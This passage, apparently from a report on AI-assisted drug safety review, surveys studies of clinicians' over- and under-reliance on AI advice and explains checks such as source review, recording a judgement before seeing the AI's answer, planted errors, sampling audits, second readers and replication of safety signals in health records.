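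Unlike an alert, which is a short warning, a language model supplies an argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

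Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both groups got the same advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points on the other three, twice the average difference. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

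*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with a newer model, tested a warning system. Seventy-two doctors trained to use AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The method relies on the other models detecting the mistake. That may be easier with an error inserted by a researcher than with one that several models would make for the same reason, such as missing a reaction too new to appear in their training data.

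Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made by itself. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported the response and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's responses, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

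The citations strongly influenced which advice the doctors accepted. Doctors who had been wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When doctors had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only eight of 23 if they thought one did.

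That last comparison covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Some questions may have been confusing, making both the wrong answer and its citation look convincing. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on source links. These doctors had opened and judged the cited passages, and most of those who thought a passage supported a wrong answer gave up a right one. In drug safety, a link to the sentence "he recovered within five weeks of stopping the tablet" would support a verdict of "probable" for the 58-year-old man without mentioning the antibiotic.

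*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

### How far experience protects

The most striking figures on over-reliance come from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results:

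| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the advice was right, so an employer who saw only those results could not tell how much the groups differed when it was wrong. With wrong advice, beginners got about 80% of the images wrong and veterans about 55%.

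A wrong rating on this scale does not always mean a missed cancer, and a clinic would soon stop using advice that is wrong 30% of the time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a separate experiment that measured missed cancers directly. The typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so part of the drop in detection arose before they made any judgement.

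Other studies also found that beginners are more easily misled, but differ on how well experience protects reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with correct and deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. The trainees chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones, and the decline was concentrated among those early in their training.

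*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a counterexample from aviation, a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Pilots may learn to stop checking after years with reliable instruments, and assessors could do the same after months of good summaries.

Experience probably helps most when the expert has seen many similar cases and can sense that the advice is odd. A senior assessor has that advantage when reviewing reports of liver injury after a well-known antibiotic. She has much less of it with a new drug and a reaction nobody has linked to it, the kind of case signal detection is meant to find.

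### Officials who follow advice selectively

Regulators are also public officials, and some of their decisions are politically contested. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands on how people in public-sector roles use algorithmic advice. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach recount that participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a person from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and did not defer to the algorithm uniformly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to accept advice that matches existing beliefs "selective adherence".

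The evidence on serving officials is weaker than this summary suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the selective pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. The test followed a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which the researchers suspected had made officials more alert. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's own hiring experiment, people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were more likely to overlook the algorithm's bias.

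If the pattern extends to beliefs about medicines, it would matter most for disputed signals such as those from VAERS, the US vaccine database. Suppose two teams receive the same 100 AI-written assessments, of which 50 point towards a vaccine injury and 50 point away from one. A team that distrusts vaccines accepts 40 of the first 50 and 20 of the others. A team that trusts them does the reverse. An audit of acceptance rates would find no difference, because each team accepts 60 assessments, even though the first team accepts twice as many suspected injuries. Each team could also cite the AI's assessments as impartial support for its conclusion.

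The auditor would have to count acceptances separately for each direction and include some assessments with known errors in both directions. No experiment seems to have tried this with drug or vaccine signals, and professional assessors may be more disciplined than the participants in these studies.

### Experts who ignore good advice

Besides relying too much on AI, experts also fail to use its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*, access to a language model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnoses, even though the model alone outperformed them.

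Chanda and colleagues published counts that can be used to calculate how much their doctors lost in this way. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 cases in which the doctor's first answer was wrong, and wrong in 48 of the 521 in which the doctor's first answer was right. CORA's own accuracy was therefore 87.5%.

| Way of answering the same 736 questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
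| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| Accepting CORA's answer every time | 87.5% |
| Choosing the right answer whenever either had it | 94.0% |

The doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer from CORA. In 61 cases they kept a wrong answer when CORA offered the right one, and in 17 they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. They therefore lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. Removing the doctors would still be wasteful because they knew some answers that CORA did not, as the last row shows, but it is difficult to recognise which ones.

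A pathology trial supports the same conclusion. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings of lung tissue with AI help. Pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 4,327 readings and replaced a wrong one with a correct one in 477. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings. If the 460 readings outside those two groups all ended in a wrong diagnosis, the AI was right in at least 340 of them.

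Trust and distrust can both be misplaced in the same group. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' trust ratings with the accuracy of the output. With a model that couldn't use tools to check its reasoning, doctors trusted a wrong output 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times. These counts are based on ratings, and a doctor who distrusts an answer on a questionnaire may still act on it.

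Averages across many studies favour using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses published that year in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied with the model and the type of case, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. The paper also describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors improved whether they or the AI gave the first opinion, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Lu and colleagues' reviewers, who did beat their model, are an encouraging but very small exception.

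Most of these gains come from questions that the AI usually answers correctly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) after incorrect feedback. On those figures, the feedback improves overall accuracy for the whole group if it is right more than about 26% of the time, and for students if it is right more than about 42% of the time. For a rare and serious harm, though, accuracy on the few cases the AI gets wrong may be the relevant figure.

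### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Long use of AI might also make experts worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight such growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

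That is a drop of about a fifth within months, among doctors who had each performed thousands of examinations. Critics replied that the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies after introducing the software, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The study also can't distinguish a lost skill from a habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, which might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work.

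For assessors, the skill at risk would be noticing which detail matters in a long narrative. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, lists deskilling among the main risks for ultrasound staff and cites calls for training that preserves their ability to work unaided. An agency could test for a decline by giving assessors a few cases without AI before it introduces the tool and every quarter afterward, then comparing the results.

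### What carries over to signal review

Wrong advice lowered accuracy among students, pharmacists, radiologists and doctors with special AI training. It would very probably do the same among drug safety assessors, since there is no obvious reason why they would be immune. The effect could be larger or smaller in drug safety than it was in these experiments.

One reason is that participants saw errors often. The advice was wrong in 18% of the pharmacists' cases, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases given to one group of doctors in the Pakistani trial. People who see that many mistakes have a chance to become suspicious. An assessor whose tool makes a serious mistake once in 200 summaries has almost no such chance, so she may check less than the participants did. On the other hand, she knows that real patients depend on her decision, and she can ask a colleague or set a case aside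 until the next day.

Her task is also less clear-cut. Ball and colleagues describe case review at FDA as many varied tasks in which reviewers use clinical expertise to interpret many features. A multiple-choice question has one best answer, and a pharmacist can settle a doubt by looking at two pictures. After an hour's reading, she may still be unsure whether a drug caused the event, which makes it more tempting to accept the software's answer.

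Researchers can calculate over-reliance only if they know which advice was wrong. Assessors may not learn whether a new safety signal is real for years, if ever, so a regulator can't measure their over-reliance by waiting for outcomes. Even in fields where outcomes are known sooner, researchers seldom collect the data needed to measure it during everyday work. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

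Signals also pass through teams and committees, while the experiments tested people deciding individually. A group can correct one member's mistake if its members reach their views separately. Suppose nine committee members each have a 30% chance of accepting a wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts it about 10% of the time. If all nine rely on the same faulty digest, so that they either all accept the conclusion or all reject it, the chance stays at 30%. Real committees fall somewhere between these two cases. The near-perfect agreement among Lu and colleagues' assisted reviewers is a reason to suspect that a shared AI output moves committees closer to the second case.

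The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run, because part of an assessor's work has a known answer. Anyone can check that the 58-year-old man's report mentions dark urine before the first dose, even though nobody can say for certain whether the tablet injured his liver. Researchers could give assessors case reports with accurate summaries, with summaries that leave out one decisive fact, or with no summary, and record how often they find the fact and how they rate the case. The researchers would need about 80 independent decisions in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards, and somewhat more if each assessor handles several cases.

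## Checking the source and judging before seeing the AI's answer

The medical students who followed wrong prescribing alerts had a standard drug reference available throughout. An assessor with access to the original evidence may likewise never open it, or may open it only after a summary has shaped what she expects to find. Organisations can build checks into the review, but every check misses some errors, and most take up time that the software was supposed to save.

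### Source review

In a source review, the assessor rebuilds the case from the original report. For example, the AI summary for the 58-year-old man with liver injury left out his early symptoms and his antibiotic. Suppose a pharmacist has also reported his case.

| What she checks | What she finds | What it means for the case |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | He took the blood-pressure tablet, but the doctor gave no dose | She has to ask |
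| Timing | Dark urine from 8 March, first tablet on 10 March | The illness probably began before the treatment |
| Other causes | Negative hepatitis tests, but also an antibiotic that can harm the liver | The antibiotic is a plausible cause |
| Duplicates | The pharmacist's report has the same age and dates | Probably the same man, so she counts one case |

She then asks the doctor for the dose and any other details missing from the narrative, such as whether the man drank heavily. The doctor may take weeks to reply or never reply, so follow-up makes most sense when the answer could change the rating.

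If the AI output cites papers, the assessor looks up every one. She checks that the paper exists, that it concerns the same drug and reaction, and that its results support the sentence citing it. She also checks whether its patients are already in the database, because she may have already counted a published case. The first check would catch the nonexistent studies that FDA staff said Elsa cited, but real papers still need the other checks. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models on drug-induced liver injury, notes that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. It also warns that a model may treat a lack of retrieved evidence as reassuring. If a summary mentions "no published cases", she therefore needs to know what the software searched.

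She also has to check that the source text was not itself produced by software. CIOMS notes that assessors may weigh a narrative that software generated from structured fields differently from one in the reporter's own words. They can do this only if the record shows where the text came from. Machine translation raises the same problem. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested a language model that turned Japanese case reports held by the drug company GSK into English narratives. An assessor who used one of those narratives to check an AI-written summary would be comparing one AI output with another.

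Their study also shows that a readable translation can contain many errors. Drug safety experts compared 210 of the model's translations with English versions that bilingual colleagues had checked. They gave most translations acceptable marks on general scales such as completeness, yet found drug-name errors in 59% and adverse-event errors in 66%. The model was small and is now old, so these rates don't apply to current tools. But a reader with only the English text would have had trouble spotting a wrong drug name, since it can look as plausible as the right one.

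Links from a summary to passages in the source make this comparison faster. They help most when they open the full narrative at the right place, so that the assessor also sees the surrounding sentences. The check becomes a formality if she only confirms that the quoted sentence exists. An organisation can make this harder to do by asking her for facts found only in the narrative, such as the date of the first symptom and the last other drug the patient took. In the man's case, either answer would have exposed the problem, but ticking a box marked "source checked" would not have.

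Source review can catch invented facts, omissions and wrong dates in the cases an assessor opens. It does not help with reports that a triage program put at the bottom of the queue or that a database search missed.

### Recording a judgement first

An assessor who reads a summary before the narrative may look for details that confirm the summary. She can avoid this by reading the narrative first and recording her rating, her main reason and the most likely other cause. The screen shows the AI's answer only after she has done this. She may then change her rating, but the system keeps the first version and prompts her to explain the change.

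Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, or designs that make people think before they accept advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of it with opposite results. In one, physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when they saw the AI's advice after forming their own view. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first. The radiologists who had already committed to a view rarely changed their minds and rated the AI as less useful.

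In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, 50 licensed US pharmacists compared pictures of pills with the prescribed medicine. Each did 100 comparisons without AI, 100 with the AI's advice visible from the start, and 100 in which they decided first and saw the advice only if it disagreed with their decision. The model is normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose pictures that lowered its accuracy to about 79%. After each AI-assisted comparison, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

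Participants' trust changed by an average of about 15 points when the AI contradicted them, 6 when its advice was visible from the start, and 3 when it silently agreed. The researchers conclude that trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a correct prescription. That finding needs confirmation, because the paper lists 76 trials of one type where its stated design implies about 800. The paper also reports trust, not accuracy, so it can't show whether deciding first leads to better decisions.

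The paper's counts do show what happened after pharmacists committed themselves:

| Pharmacist's first decision | AI disagreed and spoke up | AI agreed and stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 837 | 3,692 |
| Wrong | 194 | 51 |

The AI challenged 194 of the pharmacists' 245 mistakes, or 79%. Its error rate was similar whether the pharmacists were wrong (21%) or right (18%), so their errors were nearly independent. This independence is why it is useful for people to form a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. But 81% of the challenges were wrong, because the pharmacists were much more accurate than the weakened AI. If the AI had worked at its normal accuracy and the errors had stayed independent, nearly four in five challenges would have been right. An organisation should therefore compare its staff and its tool on the same cases before letting the tool interrupt them.

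Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees with the person's also doesn't catch mistakes they share, such as the 51 in the table. Answering first doesn't fully protect a right answer either. The dermatology doctors who used CORA all answered before they saw its response, and they still changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is useful in drug safety partly because it helps a regulator measure the AI's influence. The regulator often can't find out who was right about a signal, but it can count how often assessors change their ratings after seeing the AI's answer, and in which direction. If nearly every change moves towards the AI's answer, auditors can reread those cases. The drawback is that assessors have to read the whole narrative, so the AI gives a second opinion but no longer saves reading time. An agency could limit the extra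 reading by initially hiding the AI's answer only in a random tenth of cases and in all those with serious consequences.

### Planted errors and training

An organisation can measure how well its staff check summaries by planting errors in their normal work. It might delete the antibiotic from a correct summary, put the case in an assessor's queue without telling her, and see whether she notices the omission before rating the case. The software must then remove the planted case before anyone counts it as a real patient.

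Suppose ten assessors each read 1,000 summaries a year, one in 200 real summaries contains a serious error, and the organisation plants an error in one summary in 50. Each assessor then sees about five real errors and 20 planted ones a year. If one assessor catches 16 of her 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, which is too wide to judge her by. If the whole team catches 160 of its 200, the interval is about 74% to 85%.

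The result also helps estimate how many real errors got through:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If the team found 40 real errors, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so about ten remain in the files. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Planting obvious errors, such as a pregnancy in the record of a 58-year-old man, will make the detection rate too high.

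Planting errors also makes them about five times as common in this example, which may keep assessors more alert. But assessors might start to doubt good summaries, so the organisation should include correct but odd-looking cases and count how many of them assessors reject.

Whole signals are harder to plant than missing facts. CIOMS notes that researchers can't hide the outcome of historical safety signals from experts, who would recognise a famous drug and its side effect. Duplicate detection is easier to test. CIOMS describes a way to judge automatic groupings by asking an expert to find an unrelated "intruder" among items the software grouped together. An agency could adapt this by adding a different patient's report to a group of duplicates and seeing whether the reviewer removes it.

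CIOMS also suggests using simulated false positives in a training environment. A trainee might receive ten flagged reports, three of which the instructor has deliberately flagged in error because they are duplicates or have an obvious other cause. She practises rejecting them, with feedback and no risk to patients. This trains people to avoid commission errors, but it does little to prevent omission errors unless the exercise also includes unflagged reports with real problems, so that trainees learn that a missing flag can be wrong.

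Training also needs to cover the particular tool. CIOMS recommends teaching staff when a system's known limits require a person to review its output. For a summariser, that could mean practising on cases in which symptoms began before the first dose. CIOMS also warns that experts may dismiss an unexpected output that is correct. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, because flawed advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan.

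### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

If auditors check only the reports that software flags, they can learn how many flags are false but not how many problems the software missed. To estimate the number missed, they need to check a random sample of the unflagged reports. Even if a large sample contains no missed problems, the rest of the unflagged reports could still contain many.

Suppose a share p of the unflagged reports contains a problem. The chance that a random sample of n reports contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives n × p ≈ 3, hence the rule of three:

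upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

A clean sample of 3,000 reports therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is probably below 0.1%. For a database with a million unflagged reports, and ten minutes to read each report in the sample, the rule gives these limits:

| Reports read, no errors found | Upper limit on error rate | Problems that could remain | Reading time |
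|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 hours |

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every problem in the sample. If she notices 80%, the limit after 3,000 clean reports rises to 0.125%. She is also searching for something very rare, so planted errors belong in the audit sample too.

A low overall error rate can also hide a cluster of errors. If the 30 liver reports on the blood-pressure tablet were among the million unflagged ones, a random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 9% chance of including any of them. Auditors can improve their odds by sampling separately from groups in which the software is likely to fail, such as new drugs, translated reports and reports by patients. Suppose translated reports make up 1% of the total and the software misreads 5% of them. A simple random sample of 3,000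 would contain about 30 translated reports, of which one or two would be misread. If auditors instead read 300 reports from each of ten groups, including translated reports, they would see about 15 misread translations, enough to reveal a pattern. However, finding no errors in a group's 300 reports would show only that its error rate is probably below about 1%.

Random audits don't work for finding duplicates the software missed. In CIOMS's example, 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, and a randomly chosen pair has a one in ten million chance of being a match. An auditor could compare random pairs for a lifetime without finding one. Checking pairs that scored just below the software's threshold works better, but it doesn't give an overall error rate.

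CIOMS allows organisations to reduce human checks gradually as evidence of good performance builds up. That evidence accumulates slowly, as the rule of three shows, and each new software version makes part of it out of date. After a change, CIOMS recommends sampling the affected outputs. The organisation can also rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers, which takes very little effort once the set exists.

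### Second readers

A second assessor can catch what the first missed, provided she doesn't start from the same AI summary or see her colleague's rating. Hakim and colleagues used a strict version of this method to evaluate their translations. Software randomly assigned cases to reviewers, two experts rated each case independently, and the system sent disagreements to a senior expert.

People relax when they share responsibility, so the first reader shouldn't know which cases will get a second reading. This also makes rereading only some cases more useful, since any case might be chosen.

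Having a second reviewer read each case adds a lot of work to causality assessment. The FDA study that found full agreement on only 61% of reports used three reviewers, according to Ball and colleagues. They chose between two classes, so on each of the other reports exactly two reviewers agreed, which is one of the three possible pairs. Two reviewers therefore agreed on average in 61% + 39% ÷ 3 = 74% of cases. An agency that gave every case two readers could expect to send about one in four to a third reader.

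Some of those disagreements would reflect real uncertainty, and a majority vote wouldn't remove it. Second readers are more useful for questions with a checkable answer. Two people can disagree for good reason about whether the tablet harmed the man's liver, but if only one of them recorded the dark urine on 8 March, the other missed it.

An AI can also be the second reader. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a paper on supervising clinical language models, cites a study across 16 medical specialties in which pharmacists using a language model detected serious harms 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone. This substantial gain is a reason to use AI to question human judgements as well as to prepare them.

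### Software that checks software

Hakim and colleagues tested three automatic checks, or guardrails, on their translation model. The most successful one looked up every drug mentioned in the Japanese source and the English translation, matched brand names to generic names, and raised an alarm if a drug appeared in only one text. In 20 randomly chosen cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented.

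That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%. The check also missed some misspelled names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same text, and it wasn't designed to detect errors about what happened when the patient stopped the drug.

The same idea could help with summaries. Comparing drug names would have flagged the 58-year-old man's antibiotic, which appeared in the narrative but not in the summary. It would also flag every harmless omission, such as a vitamin the patient took years ago, so someone would have to decide which drugs a summary may leave out. A simple date rule could catch the other problem in his case by flagging any symptom that began before the first dose, as long as the software had extracted both dates correctly.

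The second guardrail was meant to keep out documents that weren't case reports by measuring how much each one differed from known reports. It scored a randomly chosen unrelated document as more unusual than a genuine report about 80% of the time. That is not accurate enough to discard documents automatically, since some real reports would be discarded too, but the score could be used to flag unusual documents for a person to review.

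The third highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, but clinically accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty scores than inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. A reviewer who read only the highlighted words could have missed the worst mistakes. Anyone who wants to use a confidence display should first test whether low confidence goes with more errors.

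Hakim and colleagues give another reason to run such checks before a human sees the text. A reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember the name as part of the case. Removing it first with a dictionary lookup avoids that risk and doesn't require anyone's attention.

A second language model can check things that a dictionary can't, such as whether a summary overstates the evidence. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes such automated judging alongside expert scoring of sampled outputs. CIOMS notes that model judges can handle large volumes. It also says that the judge should ideally be a different model from the one it judges, and that people usually need to calibrate it against their own ratings.

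Using a different model to check summaries helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose a summariser omits a decisive fact in 10% of cases, and a checker catches 80% of omissions in general. If the checker catches 80% of the summariser's omissions too, 2% of all cases will still have an undetected omission. If it catches only 40% because both models tend to miss facts in the same vague narratives, 6% will.

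Some evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a test in which six language models performed 1.2 million operations on health records and often failed to notice mismatched patient identities. In another study it cites, prompts that applied social pressure raised the rate of harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16% across 20 models. These results concern kinds of error and don't establish how often two models fail on the same case, which determines how much a checker adds. GPT-4 failed in this way when it approved GPT-3.5's dangerous HIV plan, but one example isn't enough to estimate the rate.

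An organisation can measure how often a second model misses the same omissions as the summariser by running it on a few hundred summaries with omissions that people have confirmed, and counting how many it catches. The omissions should be real mistakes by the summariser, because the second model may catch artificial ones more easily. Until the organisation knows the result, it has little basis for letting the second model replace a human check.

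### Deciding which cases get the full check

These checks take time, and CIOMS acknowledges that a poor AI system can create more manual work than it saves if its output takes a long time to verify. If a tool saves 20 minutes a case, roughly what the GPT-4 form-filling trial estimated, a ten-minute source review would use half of that saving, and a 30-minute independent second reading would take longer than the tool saved.

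| Policy for 100 cases | Checking time | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 hours | 33 hours |
| Source review of every case | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Source review and second reader for every case | 67 hours | None (33 hours lost) |
| Both for the 20 riskiest cases, source review for a random eight of the rest | 15 hours | 19 hours |

The last policy takes slightly less work than reviewing every source once, and it protects the riskiest cases much better. But 72 cases get no source review, so the policy depends on choosing the right 20 to review.

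FDA rates model risk by combining how much the AI's output influences a decision, compared with other evidence, with how much harm a wrong decision could do. CIOMS reproduces this approach. A suggested code for a well-known drug scores low on both factors, while a summary scores high on both if it is all an assessor reads before closing a signal on a new drug. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend matching the level of automation to each task's risk and setting in advance when a person has to step in.

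Applied to single cases, this would prioritize deaths, reactions that aren't on the label, new drugs, cases where the reaction returned on a second exposure, and any case that could change the decision on a signal. Decisions to close a signal deserve at least as much checking as decisions to pursue it, because a closed signal may not get the further review that a pursued one will.

Staff shouldn't rely only on the software under review to decide which cases are risky. If it misreads a hospital stay as a routine visit, it could summarise the case wrongly and exempt it from checking. Staff can reduce this danger by using facts that the AI didn't produce, such as the drug's approval date, and by checking a random sample of the supposedly safe cases. When a sample reveals a failure, the response has to extend beyond the sampled cases. CIOMS gives the example of a program that overlooks signs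 that a case is serious. People might then review every case it classified as non-serious until they understand the fault.

For some tasks, the necessary checks may take as much work as the tool saves, and CIOMS accepts that an organisation may then have to stop using it. Checking causality verdicts comes close to this, since an assessor can verify one only by assessing the case herself. Duplicate detection is a much better candidate for automation, partly because, as Ball and colleagues point out, a wrong match generally does less harm than a wrong judgement about cause.

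## Replicating a signal before acting on it

Even if an assessor opens all 30 liver reports on the blood-pressure tablet and finds that they describe 30 different people, the dates fit, and nobody had taken an antibiotic, the signal can still be false. Some people develop liver injury whatever they take, and a doctor who sees it three weeks after a new prescription has good reason to report it. Rereading the reports can't settle whether the tablet is responsible, because they leave out the patients who took it and stayed well.

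Replicating a signal means testing it again in different data, with a different method or by a separate team. This can bring in patients missing from the original data. In the United States, figures on drug use are scattered across insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and health systems, according to The Scientist. Regulators therefore use insurance claims and health records, which show how many people took a drug and what happened to similar people who took something else.

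Even a comparison group can mislead. In this invented example, doctors prefer the tablet for patients who already have liver disease, because the liver has to break down the older alternative:

| | Tablet: new users | Tablet: liver injuries | Older drug: new users | Older drug: liver injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing liver disease | 30,000 | 30 | 10,000 | 10 |
| No liver disease | 70,000 | 7 | 90,000 | 9 |
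| Total | 100,000 | 37 | 100,000 | 19 |

The tablet's users have nearly twice as many injuries overall, even though the risk is the same on both drugs, at one in 1,000 for patients with liver disease and one in 10,000 for the rest. The difference arises because a larger share of the tablet's users have liver disease. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and an analysis that ignored liver disease would confirm a false signal.

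### What counts as replication

The weakest form of replication is to run the same analysis again. If a second analyst takes the same reports and also gets a reporting odds ratio of 3.1, the first analyst probably calculated it correctly. If AI extracted the data, the second analyst has to start from the original reports, since reusing the extracted fields would repeat any extraction errors.

Applying a different method to the same data tests more of the assumptions. In a self-controlled case series, researchers compare periods when a person was taking a drug with periods when the same person wasn't. Fixed traits such as genes can't distort the result, although an illness that worsened just before the prescription still can. *Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding Among Dabigatran Users* used this design to study a blood thinner and found no more bleeding during treatment than outside it.

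Independent data provide the strongest test of a signal because they come from other patients and were recorded for another purpose. Hospitals file insurance claims to get paid, so news coverage is less likely to inflate the number of claims than the number of side-effect reports. But two databases can include the same people. If analysts find the original 30 patients again in a hospital database, they have only counted them twice, so they should exclude those cases or study a later period.

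Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues propose building study designs such as the self-controlled case series into AI systems, which could make testing faster. However, if a system tests a pattern in the same data where it found it, the result is not a replication.

### Testing a signal in health records

FDA's main tool is Sentinel, which began as a pilot called Mini-Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. FDA sends them a program, which they run on their own data. A full test of the tablet would go roughly like this:

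1. The team fixes the protocol. It names the comparison drug, the outcome, the follow-up period and the main analysis, and publishes them before seeing any results. Otherwise it could try ten definitions of liver injury and report the most convenient one.
2. It checks whether the databases contain enough users and record the outcome well enough.
3. It selects new users, for example people who had taken neither drug in the previous 183 days. Long-term users would bias the comparison, because people who reacted badly in the first weeks have already stopped.
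4. It defines liver injury by diagnosis codes, ideally after comparing a sample of coded cases with the medical records.
5. It counts injuries and days at risk from the first prescription until the supply runs out, plus a short margin.
6. It balances the groups. A propensity score is the probability that a patient would receive the tablet rather than the older drug, given age, illnesses and other medicines. The team matches patients with similar scores.
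7. It repeats the analysis with negative controls, which are outcomes the tablet can't plausibly cause, such as ingrown toenails.
8. It combines the partners' results and checks whether reasonable changes to the definitions alter them.

Matching can't balance factors missing from the records, such as heavy drinking. Negative controls can reveal some of the resulting bias. If the tablet seems to raise the risk of 20 unrelated conditions by about 30%, the groups probably still differ, and a 40% increase in liver injury is unconvincing.

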